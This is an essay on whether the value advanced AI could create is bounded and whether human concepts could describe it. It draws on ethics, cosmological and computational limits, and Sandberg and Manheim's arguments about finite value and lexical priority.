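# Is there a limit to the value advanced AI could create, and could human concepts describe it?

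## The two questions and the concepts they need

The upper limit of value, meaning how good a world could be, is a problem in ethics and decision theory. It matters for artificial intelligence because a mind far more capable than any human mind might create far more good than exists today, by using more of the universe's resources and using them better. The two questions are how much value such a mind could create and whether human concepts could describe all of it.

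Answering one of these questions does not answer the other. Suppose a civilisation could keep adding planets full of people who are happy in ordinary ways, for ever. The total value would have no limit, and human concepts could describe any part of it. Suppose instead that the best thing any mind could make is a kind of experience no human can conceive, and that after a modest amount of it nothing more would be worth making. Value would then have a low limit, and human concepts could describe almost none of it.

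Philosophers asked versions of both questions long before there were computers. AI raises them again because it suggests a way to produce value. *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft from Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the long-term future, describes how this could work with digital minds, which are minds that run on computer hardware. If such minds are possible, a future civilisation could search for designs that yield unusually high welfare from given resources, then run enormous numbers of exact copies of the best ones. The copying bears on how much value there could be, while the search bears on whether anyone today could describe it, since the search could go beyond minds that resemble human ones. In April 2026, Forethought still wrote of digital minds as a prospect.

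### Two kinds of ceiling

A limit on the value advanced AI could create might be practical or principled. A practical ceiling is the most value anyone could create with the matter, energy and time within reach. More resources would raise it, as another sack of flour lets a baker make more loaves. A principled ceiling comes from the nature of value or of rational choice, and more resources would not raise it. A student sitting an exam marked out of 100 faces a similar limit, because no amount of extra study will produce a score of 101.

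If both ceilings exist, the lower one limits what anyone can achieve. Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* that known physics makes the value at stake in any decision finite. This ceiling is practical because it might not exist under different physics.

Even a sound proof that value has a ceiling would not show where the ceiling is. Hofweber (2018), in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, observes that nobody can know whether the number of grains of sand on Earth on 18 February 1923 was odd or even. That number was certainly finite, and Hofweber puts today's figure at around 10<sup>24</sup>. Someone planning for the very long term needs at least a rough idea of how high the ceiling is, and they would not get one from knowing only that it is finite.

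### What has value

An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others. It does not settle what anyone ought to do, so a person can agree that one outcome is better than another and still refuse to kill or lie to bring it about.

A value-bearer is whatever has value in the first instance. It might be a whole life, a single experience, or one satisfied preference, and the choice can affect how we rank possible futures. For example, two futures could contain the same number of hours of the same happy experience, divided among a few immensely long lives in one and a great many short lives in the other. These futures may be equally good if experiences are the value-bearers, but one could be much better if lives are.

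All of those candidates concern well-being, or welfare, which is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Welfarists hold that nothing else has value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* includes a test case for this view, a universe containing only a Vermeer painting. Anyone who thinks that universe is better than an empty one accepts that something can have value without being good for anyone.

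Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three families. Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure by its duration and intensity, which is convenient for adding up value. But his view implies that an oyster's faint pleasures, if they lasted long enough, would be better than eighty years of fulfilling human life. Many people would reject the oyster's life however long it lasted. Robert Nozick raised another objection with the experience machine, a device that would supply whatever experiences a person thought most valuable, such as those of writing a great novel. Nozick thought it would be a mistake to plug in, because people want to do things and not merely to feel as if they had done them.

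Preference theorists hold that well-being consists in getting what one wants. They can explain what goes wrong on the machine, since the would-be novelist wanted to write a novel and did not. They have more difficulty with wants that rest on ignorance. An orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood may choose to remain one rather than become a cook or a gardener, without any idea of what those lives are like, even though one of them might suit him better. Preference theorists usually respond by appealing to the desires he would have if he were fully informed. It is easy to picture how the monk could learn about gardening, since a gardener could show him what the life is like. It is much less clear what full information would mean for a good that no human could understand.

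Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, make a life go better in a way that neither pleasure nor desire alone explains. Critics call this elitist because it implies that something can be good for people who neither enjoy it nor want it. A list also has to be complete, so an opponent can refute it by pointing to a good it omits. An objective list theorist can therefore easily describe the discovery of a new kind of value as the discovery of something missing from the list.

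These disagreements matter little for most present purposes. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) argues that money, health and education help people on all three theories, but only by an accident of present circumstances. A civilisation able to design its own inhabitants could fill the future with "happiness machines", beings in constant bliss without meaningful autonomy or growth. A hedonist might consider that future close to ideal, while an objective list theorist might see almost nothing of value in it. How much good a given amount of resources could produce therefore depends heavily on which theory is right.

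An axiology must also combine the welfare of many beings into one overall judgment. The simplest rule is the total view, on which the value of a population is the sum of its members' welfare.

### Putting numbers on value

Adding up values requires numbers, which a ranking does not provide. Sandberg and Manheim point out that a person who trades one banana for two apples has not shown that a banana is worth twice as much as an apple. The trade shows that the person prefers the two apples, but not by how much.

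Gambles provide the missing scale. Give extinction the value zero, and suppose that a 50–50 chance of future X or extinction is exactly as good as future Y for certain. Writing v for the value function, the rule that assigns each outcome its number:

½ · v(X) + ½ · 0 = v(Y), so v(X) = 2 · v(Y).

X is worth twice Y. If a one-in-ten chance of X, with extinction otherwise, were exactly as good as Y for certain, X would be worth ten times Y.

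The method works only for a moral view that meets four conditions, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out. Of any two prospects, one must be better or they must be equally good. Rankings must not be circular. Any outcome that lies between a better and a worse one must be exactly as good as some gamble between those two. Mixing the same third possibility into two prospects, with the same probability, must not reverse their ranking. Some reasonable views do not meet all four conditions. Someone who thinks that certain outcomes cannot be compared rejects the first. Someone who thinks that even the smallest chance of one good is worth more than any amount of another rejects the third.

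Only the differences between these numbers are meaningful, so "twice as good" here means twice as far above extinction. The scale also reflects caution about risk, because a person who turns down the coin flip out of caution has, by this definition, valued X at less than twice Y, regardless of how they would compare the two futures directly.

Forethought assigns a value of 1 to a best feasible future, one at about the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go for humanity. *No Easy Eutopia* argues that many futures that look wonderful have a value below 0.5. By the definition above, a coin flip between a best feasible future and extinction would then be better than a guarantee of one of those wonderful-looking futures. Forethought admits that this claim, put this way, is not intuitively obvious. A reader who finds the coin flip appalling has reason to doubt either the low number or one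 of the four conditions.

Given a scale of value, the main division among axiologies is between bounded and unbounded views. A view is bounded if no possible world could exceed some fixed amount of value, and unbounded otherwise. On a linear view, one kind of unbounded view, the most value anyone can achieve grows in proportion to the resources used, so ten galaxies could hold ten times the value of one. (Value might also grow without limit but faster or slower than resources; Forethought sets those possibilities aside as less plausible.) On a toy bounded view, by contrast, the first galaxy might bring the world halfway to the maximum and each further galaxy close half of the remaining gap. Two galaxies would then reach 75 per cent of the maximum and ten would reach 99.9 per cent, so a billion more would add only about 0.1 per cent.

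The linear and bounded views differ most sharply over gambles. Suppose one option guarantees two well-used galaxies, and the other is a coin flip between some larger prize and extinction. On the linear view, the coin flip is better if the prize is more than four galaxies. On the toy bounded view, two galaxies are already worth 75 per cent of the maximum, so no prize can be worth twice as much, and the guarantee is always better. A bounded view therefore puts a ceiling on value in principle, while a linear view has only a practical ceiling in a universe with finite resources.

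### Four ways a concept can fall short

People use evaluative concepts to judge things good or bad, and philosophers divide these concepts into thin and thick. Thin concepts, such as "good" and "wrong", evaluate a thing while describing almost nothing about it. Thick concepts, such as "kind", "cruel" and "tactful", both evaluate and describe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives the example of selfishness, since a bad act is selfish only if the agent also gives herself some priority over others. Thick concepts vary between cultures. "Chaste" has a role only within a certain kind of sexual morality, and some societies may have no concept of courage.

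The thin concept "good" may well apply to every good thing there could be, but calling something good hardly describes it. Describing it requires thick concepts or ordinary non-evaluative ones, and humans might lack the ones they need. People might be unable to imagine the valuable thing, form a concept of it, see that it is good, or say how good it is.

The best-known case of failed imagination comes from Nagel's *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974). Bats perceive mainly by sonar, and Nagel argued that humans cannot imagine what this is like for the bat, because human imagination draws its material from human experience. Someone who pictures themselves hanging upside down in an attic is only picturing a person behaving like a bat. People still have some concepts that apply to bat experience. They can describe bat sonar as a form of three-dimensional forward perception and suppose that bats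 feel hunger and fear. Hofweber notes a similar gap in everyday talk. Someone who says that words cannot express how happy they are could report the degree of happiness (for example, "maximally happy"), but the report would not give the listener the feeling.

Lacking a concept is a more serious limit than lacking imagination. In an example from the Oxford University Press blog (2017), a squirrel cannot represent the fact that there is an economic crisis in Greece, and a more vivid imagination would not help it. Some facts are beyond people only because they lack the time. Nobody could state the distance between every two grains of sand on Earth, though each distance is easy to state. People can also lack a concept only because nobody has developed it yet. Nagel's example is the transfinite numbers, which would have existed even if the Black Death had killed everyone before Georg Cantor discovered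 them. Hofweber reserves the term "completely ineffable" for what human beings could not think or say even with unlimited time and memory. Longer lives, better memories or a good teacher could close the milder gaps, but they would not bring a completely ineffable good within reach of minds like ours.

A person can also have a full description of something and miss its value. Philosophers of religion discuss this failure in reply to the argument that a good God would not permit the suffering people see. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism*, defenders of the reply compare human beings to an infant who cannot evaluate its parents' plans, or to a novice who watches a chess grandmaster. The novice can report every move correctly and still not see what a given move is for. Michael Bergmann, one of these philosophers, adds that people have no good reason to think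 the possible goods they know of are representative of all possible goods. His claim does not depend on theism. It removes a reason for confidence that the human list of goods is complete, but it is not evidence that anything is missing.

Finally, a person may grant that something is good and have no idea how good. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on transformative experience recounts the philosopher L. A. Paul's example of tasting durian, a fruit with a notorious smell, for the first time. Before trying it, a person can neither imagine the taste nor say how they will value it. The second failure can also occur without the first. Someone who vividly remembers the tastes of both durian and mango may still be unable to say how good durian is on the scale of gambles, because that requires saying what chance of getting a durian would be exactly as good as getting a mango for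 certain.

Some philosophers reply to Paul that testimony can be enough, because a person can ask people who have tried the fruit or become parents and choose sensibly based on their answers. But those people have much the same senses and brain as the person asking. Nagel held that one creature can grasp what another's experience is like only if the two are sufficiently alike, and that this gets harder the more they differ. If a mind of a quite different design reported an experience of great value, a human listener could not rely on that likeness and would need other grounds for believing the report.

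## What physics allows

The practical limit on value depends first on how much matter and energy a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach. The speed of light and the expansion of space together determine that amount.

### The affectable universe

Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so a flash of light that leaves Earth today will never reach most of the galaxies astronomers can see. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) uses the term "affectable universe" for the region the light can reach. The edge of that region, which cosmologists call the event horizon, is now 16.5 billion light-years away. Ord estimates that the region contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 per cent of those in the observable universe, and between 10<sup>21</sup> and 10<sup>23</sup> stars.

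Sandberg and Manheim put the horizon at 14.5 billion light-years. They may have confused it with the Hubble radius of 14.4 billion light-years, the distance at which galaxies recede from Earth at the speed of light. Ord notes that even professionals often mistake the Hubble radius for the limit of what anyone can affect. The limit is farther out, because light sent from Earth can catch up with some galaxies beyond the Hubble radius. A sphere with the Hubble radius would hold about two-thirds as much matter as one extending to the true limit, so the error would be modest for estimates of this kind.

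Slower travel would put far more matter out of reach. Ships that averaged a tenth of the speed of light would reach a tenth as far in every direction, and so a thousandth as much matter. Much of the matter within reach may also be useless. Ord estimates that 98 per cent of it is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to handle, or plasma spread very thinly between the galaxies.

A civilisation that delayed expanding into space would lose little at first. About three galaxies move out of reach each year, but that is only one part in five billion of the volume of space a civilisation could affect. Waiting ten million years before setting out would lose about 0.2 per cent of that volume, and waiting a billion years would lose about 20 per cent. After some 150 billion years, the Milky Way and its immediate neighbours, 55 galaxies in all, would be cut off from everything else.

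### Whether the horizon is there

All of this assumes that the expansion will go on accelerating. The distance that light leaving now can eventually cover, measured on a map that expands along with space, is

χ = c ∫ dt / a(t),

where the integral runs from today to the infinite future, c is the speed of light and a(t) is the scale of space at time t relative to today. As a(t) grows, each further year of travel takes the light across less of the map. There is a horizon if these shrinking steps add up to a finite distance.

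Whether the universe has an event horizon depends on w, the pressure of whatever dominates the universe divided by its energy density. For a constant w above −1, the scale of space eventually grows as t<sup>p</sup>, with p = 2 / (3(1 + w)). There is a horizon only if the integral of 1/t<sup>p</sup> over all future time is finite, which requires p to be greater than 1 and therefore w to be below −1/3. Ordinary matter has a w of 0, so p is 2/3 and a universe dominated by matter has no event horizon. In the standard cosmological model, dark energy, which drives the acceleration of the expansion, is a cosmological constant, meaning its density stays the same however much space expands. Its w is exactly −1, so the expansion becomes exponential and there is a horizon.

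In 2021, Sandberg and Manheim knew of no evidence for or against a dark energy that changes over time, but there is now some evidence for it. In 2025, researchers combined new results from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps millions of galaxies, with data on supernovae and the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left from the early universe. The combined data disagreed with a cosmological constant at 4.2 standard deviations. Lahav and Shah (2026), in *ΛCDM in a courtroom*, report that better supernova calibration has since reduced this to between 3.2 and 3.4. Physicists normally ask for five before announcing a discovery, and 3.2 corresponds to odds of only about 5 to 1. Lahav and Shah conclude that the case is "Not Proven", a verdict in Scottish law.

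*DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) also finds a preference of about three standard deviations for evolving dark energy, without using supernova data. *Supernovae Unite* (2026), which uses 2,884 supernovae, finds a preference of 3.3 standard deviations with one statistical method but only a weak preference with another.

The horizon depends on how dark energy will behave in the distant future, though, and the data cover only the past. The hints that dark energy is evolving are compatible both with unlimited reach and with a universe that ends after a finite time. The curve that Lahav and Shah use to illustrate evolving dark energy has w at −0.75 today and rising. If w kept rising along the same line, it would pass −1/3 when distances were about one and a half times what they are now. Matter would dominate the universe again in about six billion years, and there would be no horizon. But this extends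 a two-parameter fit well outside the period it was fitted to. *Relaxation Dark Energy* (Tasinato 2026) reaches the same result in a more principled way, using a model in which dark energy and matter settle into a fixed ratio and thin out together, so the integral above grows without limit. *Evolving dark energy after DESI* (Gialamas 2026) uses a different model and finds a 93.8 per cent probability, given its data and starting assumptions, that the expansion will eventually reverse and the universe collapse. Lahav and Shah think the data do not favour a collapse.

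Ord doubts that resources would be unlimited even without a horizon. Most matter may decay before anyone can reach it, and the few remaining particles would be so far apart that collecting them might take more energy than they would yield. An endless universe would probably also contain other expanding civilisations, each of which would end up with a finite territory. Sandberg and Manheim similarly argue that several separate pieces of accepted physics would all have to be wrong for anyone to keep settling space and using its resources for ever. The new data weaken only one of those pieces.

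### Storage, speed and heat

A finite amount of matter can hold only a finite amount of information. The best-known limit is the Bekenstein bound, which the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed in 1981. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E can store at most about 2πRE/ħc bits, where c is the speed of light and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects. Roughly, this is because distinguishing more states within the same space takes more energy, and enough energy in one place collapses into a black hole.

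Sandberg and Manheim calculate that the reachable universe could store at most 8.3 × 10<sup>121</sup> bits. With Ord's larger radius, the limit would be about 1.4 × 10<sup>122</sup> bits. They give two limits for the Milky Way. The first, 2.5 × 10<sup>106</sup> bits, comes from the Bekenstein bound. They get the second, 10<sup>134</sup> bits, by multiplying a limit for one cubic centimetre by the volume of the galaxy. The smaller figure is the one to use, because the limit for a region grows with its surface area, not its volume. How close anyone could come to it depends on the storage medium. Turning all the ordinary matter in the galaxy into carbon and storing one bit on each atom would give 9.3 × 10<sup>66</sup> bits. Turning the galaxy's whole mass into light and keeping the data in beams circulating across it would give 1.3 × 10<sup>105</sup> bits, about a twentieth of the bound.

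Physics also limits how fast a computer can run. According to the Margolus–Levitin theorem, a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E of time to change into a fully distinguishable state. This allows about 6 × 10<sup>33</sup> operations per second for each joule. A kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10<sup>16</sup> joules, so a computer that could somehow use all of that energy would perform at most about 5 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations per second.

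The energy that sets the speed limit can be reused, but erasing information uses energy up. When a computer resets a memory cell to zero, two possible past states become one, and the information that distinguished them must leave the cell, normally as heat released into the surroundings. Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit at kT ln 2, where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. The cosmic microwave background is at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, so a computer that sheds its heat into it must use at least 2.6 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per bit erased.

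A computer can in principle avoid using energy to erase information by running only steps that it could also run backwards. But correcting an error requires erasing it, so any computation that has to last a very long time must use some energy to erase errors.

Ord puts the total energy of the affectable universe at about 10<sup>70</sup> joules, and ordinary matter makes up about 5 per cent of it. If a civilisation could turn all of that matter into usable energy, it could erase about 2 × 10<sup>91</sup> bits at today's background temperature. It would be very unlikely to convert that much. Stars radiate less than 0.1 per cent of their mass as light. Dropping matter into black holes would release about 5.7 per cent of its mass as energy, but no one has developed the technology to do this.

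### Thinking for ever on a finite supply

Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, falls with temperature, and an expanding universe keeps getting colder. In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson used this to argue that a civilisation with a finite store of energy could keep thinking forever.

In a simplified version, the civilisation alternates between waking and hibernating, and both the temperature of its surroundings and the energy it spends halve from one waking period to the next. Each erasure also takes half as much energy as before, so the civilisation can perform the same number in every period. It spends ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on of its original store of energy, which never adds up to more than the whole store, while the number of thoughts increases without end. The hibernations have to get longer and longer, because a colder machine takes more time to get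 rid of its heat.

Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman objected in 2000 that the scheme fails if the expansion keeps accelerating. An accelerating universe has an event horizon, which gives off faint radiation, much as a black hole does, and this radiation does not cool as space expands. Ord puts its temperature at about 10<sup>−30</sup> degrees above absolute zero. Once the surroundings have cooled to that temperature, in around 1.4 trillion years, the energy needed for each erasure stops falling, so a finite store of energy allows only a finite number of further erasures. Ord adds that some plans for endless thought need structures that grow without limit, but in an accelerating universe anything that drifts more than about 17.3 billion light-years away can never come back.

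The objection depends on there being a horizon. Ord grants that Dyson's scheme might just be possible if the acceleration ended, with w settling above −1/3. The scheme would also need some form of matter that does not decay, and Sandberg and Manheim think none would last.

Even though the universe's temperature has a floor, waiting for it to cool would allow far more computation. In 2017 Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković suggested that an advanced civilisation might gather resources, then lie dormant and do most of its computing once the universe was cold. They offered this as a reason why nobody has seen any aliens. At the floor temperature, the energy budget above would allow about 5 × 10<sup>121</sup> erasures, some 10<sup>30</sup> times as many as it would today. Ord treats the gain as an upper bound, since hardware that works reliably in such cold may be impossible to build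 and would have to run extremely slowly.

Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that there is no need to wait. The calculation assumes that a computer must dump its heat into the background radiation. But the universe today is full of systems that are far from equilibrium, and a computer can already push its disorder into those instead, one bit for each bit it erases. Bennett helped to create the theory of reversible computing, and the argument seems to rest on the right quantity, the room left for disorder, which a cold sky does not increase. If the reply is correct, the figure of 2 × 10<sup>91</sup> could be much too low even for a civilisation that does not wait. The total would still be finite, because a finite region can absorb only a limited amount of disorder.

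### From resources to lives

Several people have tried to convert these resources into a number of future lives. The simplest estimate stays on Earth. If the planet remains habitable for another billion years, there is time for ten million lifetimes of a century each, one after another. A steady population of one billion would then give

10<sup>7</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> = 10<sup>16</sup> lives.

Today's population of about eight billion would give eight times as many. The weakest assumption is that humans will survive on one planet for a billion years, given that our species is only a few hundred thousand years old.

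The philosopher Nick Bostrom went further in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which considers the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. Bostrom took it to have about 10<sup>13</sup> stars and supposed that a planet-sized computer around each one could carry out 10<sup>42</sup> operations per second. Simulating a human brain would take perhaps 10<sup>17</sup>. So the number of minds the supercluster could run at once is

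10<sup>13</sup> × 10<sup>42</sup> ÷ 10<sup>17</sup> = 10<sup>38</sup>.

If each life lasts a century, every hundred years of delay in settling the supercluster loses that many lives. All of this assumes that a simulated brain has experiences; if it does not, the number of lives lost is zero, however good the computers are.

Bostrom's later estimates cover all the stars that humanity might reach, which he put at between 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>20</sup>. For biological human beings the total was about 10<sup>35</sup>. One gets this number from the higher star count by supposing that one star in ten has a planet people could live on, and that each such planet supports a billion people for a billion years:

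10<sup>20</sup> × 1/10 × 10<sup>16</sup> = 10<sup>35</sup> lives.

The assumption about habitable planets is the doubtful part of this estimate. Nobody has yet made a lifeless planet habitable, and if only one star in a million had a suitable planet, the total would drop to 10<sup>30</sup>.

For digital minds, Bostrom's figure was about 10<sup>58</sup>, and Ord's numbers lead to much the same place. Ord puts the starlight of the whole affectable universe at 4 × 10<sup>46</sup> watts. At room temperature an erasure costs about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, so this power would pay for roughly 10<sup>67</sup> erasures per second. If the stars kept it up for 30 billion years, or 10<sup>18</sup> seconds, the total would be 10<sup>85</sup>. A century of simulated life at 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second takes about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. With one erasure per operation,

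10<sup>85</sup> ÷ (3 × 10<sup>26</sup>) ≈ 3 × 10<sup>58</sup> lives.

This calculation also depends on simulated brains having experiences. Its own weakest assumption is that computers will work at the Landauer limit, using only the minimum energy needed to erase bits.

The estimates are extremely sensitive to such choices. Going from biological to digital people multiplies the total by about 10<sup>23</sup>. Using the energy of all ordinary matter at the floor temperature, instead of starlight at room temperature, would multiply it again by more than 10<sup>36</sup>. The dispute over the radius of the horizon changes the total very little by comparison. None of these numbers measures value, since they count lives without accounting for how good each life would be.

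### The limit on economic growth

Large as these totals are, steady economic growth would run through them quickly. At 2 per cent a year, output doubles every 35 years. Over 100,000 years it would grow by a factor of

1.02<sup>100,000</sup> ≈ 10<sup>860</sup>.

Even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light cannot keep increasing the matter it reaches exponentially. It fills a sphere whose radius is proportional to the time elapsed, so the matter inside grows at most as the cube of time. Each doubling of the volume requires the elapsed time to increase by about 26 per cent, so after 100,000 years of expansion, the next doubling would take another 26,000 years. Over billions of years, growth is slower than even the cube of time because the cosmological horizon limits the total matter within reach.

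For the first 100,000 years, the speed of light would confine humanity roughly to the Milky Way. Sandberg and Manheim ask what annual return people could earn over that period if they invested everything they have today. They value the investment by treating gross world product, about $100 trillion a year, as a permanent income discounted at 2 per cent. They give the result as $50 quadrillion, but $100 trillion divided by 0.02 is $5 quadrillion. They then consider increasingly generous cases of what the galaxy might produce in return, using its entire mass, including dark matter.

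| What the galaxy produces | Total, in 2020 dollars | Return per year |
|---|---|---|
| Its whole mass as plutonium-239, at $5.24 a milligram | 1.5 × 10<sup>49</sup> | 0.075% |
| Its whole mass as 4 × 10<sup>40</sup> people, each producing $1 million a year | 4 × 10<sup>51</sup> | 0.08% |
| The same people, each producing today's gross world product every year | 4 × 10<sup>59</sup> | 0.1% |
| The same people, each producing $10<sup>100</sup> a year | 4 × 10<sup>145</sup> | 0.3% |
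| The same again, but within 60,000 years | 2.4 × 10<sup>145</sup> | 0.5% |

The error in the baseline barely changes the annual return. A tenfold smaller investment raises it by about 0.002 percentage points over 100,000 years, and by about 0.004 points over 60,000. Because returns compound over such a long time, almost any change in the starting or final amount has little effect on the annual rate. Even an absurd increase from $1 million per person to $10<sup>100</sup> raises the rate only from 0.08 to 0.3 per cent.

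Growth does not have to come from more matter. It can also come from better uses of existing matter, as it does when people write software or music. Sandberg and Manheim accept this, but the improvement would have to be enormous. Even if today's entire economy used only one kilogram of matter, taking over the whole galaxy would multiply its resources by 3 × 10<sup>42</sup>. Sustaining 2 per cent annual growth for 100,000 years would still require each kilogram to become more than 10<sup>817</sup> times as valuable. The cube law alone does not rule this out, because how much good a kilogram can produce is a question about value as well as physics. But it does show that nearly all of the growth would have to come from something other than expansion into space.

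The result affects how much weight to give benefits in the far future. One common reason for discounting them is that money invested now would grow by the time they arrived. Sandberg and Manheim argue that returns must fall close to zero over tens of thousands of years, so this reason supports only a very low discount rate. Their argument does not address the other common reason, that the benefits might never arrive.

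## Whether finite physics makes value finite

Limits on matter and energy do not by themselves limit value. Someone could accept those limits and still hold that a single human life is infinitely valuable, in which case Earth already contains infinite value. Sandberg and Manheim argue that any value that bears on a decision must be finite. They think this matters because, if possible value were infinite, any finite achievement would be exactly zero as a fraction of it, and moral progress could never bring anyone closer to the maximum.

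### From finitely many states to a best one

Their argument has three premises:

1. Value matters to ethics only through choices, and choosing means comparing one option with another.
2. A region with finite space, energy and time can be in only finitely many states that anyone could tell apart.
3. Value depends on the physical world, either because it is an objective feature of that world or because physical brains do the valuing.

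It follows that a ranking of all the possible states, from worst to best, has finitely many steps.

The number of steps could be enormous. A store of n bits has 2<sup>n</sup> possible states, so a reachable universe that holds 8.3 × 10<sup>121</sup> bits has about 10<sup>2.5 × 10<sup>121</sup></sup> possible states. This count already includes any new things people might invent and value, because every invention is an arrangement of matter. If value depends on the order in which things happen, one can count histories instead of states. A finite region that changes state a finite number of times also has finitely many histories.

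The first premise may be false, because physics may turn out to be continuous. A particle could then sit at any of infinitely many positions within even a tiny distance, so there would be infinitely many states, and value might differ between them. But if no instrument could ever tell two states apart, nobody could deliberately choose one over the other, so the difference would not affect any decision.

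A ranking with finitely many steps must have a top, but the number of steps does not determine how far the top is from the bottom. Suppose a tiny world has only three possible states: extinction, one ordinary life, or one superb life. On the scale of gambles, the superb life might be worth ten ordinary ones or 10<sup>1000</sup>, but in both cases it is two steps above extinction. A long ranking can also cover a short distance. On the toy bounded view, where each further galaxy closes half of the remaining gap to the maximum value, a billion galaxies are many steps above one galaxy but less than twice as good.

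If the universe has finitely many possible states and each state's value is a real number, then there is a finite maximum value. This is a practical ceiling, since a universe with more possible states might contain a better one. The argument does not establish how the ceiling compares with the value of an ordinary life. It also assumes that a single real number can measure each state's value, which some people deny.

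One reason to deny that finite physics makes value finite is that some goods may be incomparable. Perhaps a world full of great music is neither better nor worse than a world full of scientific knowledge, nor exactly as good. Sandberg and Manheim side with the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues against incomparability, but they also reply that it would not make value infinite. Even if nobody can compare bananas with blueberries, two blueberries are better than one, and two blueberries with a banana are better than one blueberry with a banana. This leaves a set of partial rankings, each with finitely many steps. The reply succeeds, but if goods are incomparable, there may be no single best state. The world of music and the world of knowledge might each be impossible to improve on, and no single number would then measure how good a world can be.

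### Goods that outrank all others

Lexical priority is a more serious challenge. One good has lexical priority over another if no amount of the second makes up for the loss of any of the first. The term comes from dictionaries, which list every word beginning with A before every word beginning with B, whatever letters follow. Many people would rank human lives above bananas in this way. The usual view is that no real-valued scale can represent such a ranking.

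Sandberg and Manheim reply that a finite universe can hold only a limited number of bananas, the lower good, so a large enough finite weight on the higher good will always outweigh them. They take three goods, with A above B and B above C, and suppose that the universe can hold at most M units of each. To score a bundle, they give each unit of C a weight of 1, each unit of B a weight of M + 1, and each unit of A a weight of M² + 1.

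Those weights do not work. If M is 2, they are 1, 3 and 5. Two units of B and two of C score

2 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 8,

which beats a single unit of A at 5, although A is supposed to outrank any amount of the others. The same thing happens for every M, because the lower goods together can score M² + 2M, which is always more than M² + 1.

The repair is to give A a weight of (M + 1)². With M at 2, the weights become 1, 3 and 9, and the lower goods fall one short. In general, their highest possible score is

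M(M + 1) + M = (M + 1)² − 1.

Ordinary decimal numbers work this way. If M is 9, the weights are 1, 10 and 100, and the last two digits contribute at most 99. With n goods, the highest score is (M + 1)<sup>n</sup> − 1, which is finite however many goods there are. Emelichev and Kravtsov (1995) proved the general idea in *Lexicographic optima in the multicriteria discrete optimization problem*, showing that when the set of options is finite, a suitable weighted sum can pick out any option that is best in the lexical sense.

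Sandberg and Manheim illustrate the result with fruit. The mass of the Milky Way would make about 2 × 10<sup>43</sup> bananas of 150 grams each, or 6 × 10<sup>45</sup> blueberries of half a gram. If one banana is worth more than any possible number of blueberries, and one human life more than any possible number of either, then a banana must be worth about 6 × 10<sup>45</sup> blueberries and a life about 1.2 × 10<sup>89</sup>. (They give 6 × 10<sup>88</sup> because they counted half as many blueberries.) Even an "infinitely valuable" life is therefore worth less than a googol (10<sup>100</sup>) blueberries.

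This construction shows that, among finitely many certain outcomes, a person who treats lives as infinitely valuable and a person who gives them a large enough finite value will always choose alike. It does not establish what a life is worth, because any larger weight would produce the same choices. The weights also depend on the size of the galaxy. If astronomers found that the Milky Way was twice as heavy, the value of a life in blueberries would have to quadruple, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

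Strict priority for lives and a finite scale can lead to different choices when chances are involved. Someone who gives lives strict priority may prefer any chance of saving a life, however small, to a certain blueberry. But if a life is worth 1.2 × 10<sup>89</sup> blueberries, a 10<sup>−90</sup> chance of saving one is worth only about an eighth of a blueberry, so the certain blueberry is worth more on the finite scale. A higher finite weight on lives would fix this case, but the same disagreement would arise with a smaller chance.

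### Chances too small to count

To stop this regress, Sandberg and Manheim argue that there is a smallest probability worth considering. In their example, Robert must choose between a certain dollar and a 10<sup>−100</sup> chance of $100 billion. He takes the chance. Measured by the gambles he accepts, he values the $100 billion at least 10<sup>100</sup> times as much as the dollar.

They then ask what it would take to convince Robert that he had won. His bank balance might show the money, but banks make mistakes and people forge statements. Checking the balance again adds almost no evidence, because whatever caused the first error would probably cause the second. Suppose newspaper reports and the word of everyone he knows bring the evidence to 10<sup>50</sup> to 1 in favour. Starting from odds of about 1 to 10<sup>100</sup>, he would still put the odds against having won at 10<sup>50</sup>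 to 1. Robert can work this out beforehand, so they say it would be absurd for him to give up a guaranteed dollar for a win he could never believe had happened.

People come to believe equally improbable things all the time, but Robert's case is different. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, an essay on tiny probabilities and huge stakes, gives the example of flipping a coin 20 times and writing down the results. The chance of getting exactly that sequence was about one in a million, yet a look at the paper is enough to believe it. With 332 flips, the chance is about 10<sup>−100</sup>. Robert, however, knew in advance which outcome to look for. A fraudster has no reason to fake one string of flips over another, but plenty of people might fake a message announcing a fortune. The chance of fraud or delusion is far greater than 10<sup>−100</sup>, so if Robert keeps to his original estimate,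 he will probably never believe that he won.

But he should not keep to it. Yudkowsky argues that someone who meets strong evidence for something they considered almost impossible should ask whether their original estimate was wrong. After ten years of spending the money, Robert would have good reason to ask. Sandberg and Manheim anticipate this and answer that if so little evidence can convince him, he never really put the chance at 10<sup>−100</sup>. That may be true of a perfect reasoner, but an ordinary person can make a best estimate of 10<sup>−100</sup> and also know that their estimates are sometimes badly wrong.

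It is also unclear why Robert's later beliefs should matter so much. If humanity died out tomorrow, no human would ever believe that it had happened, but people are right to care about the chance of it. Being unable to confirm an outcome is therefore not enough reason to ignore it. Sandberg and Manheim would need a further reason that applies only to very small chances.

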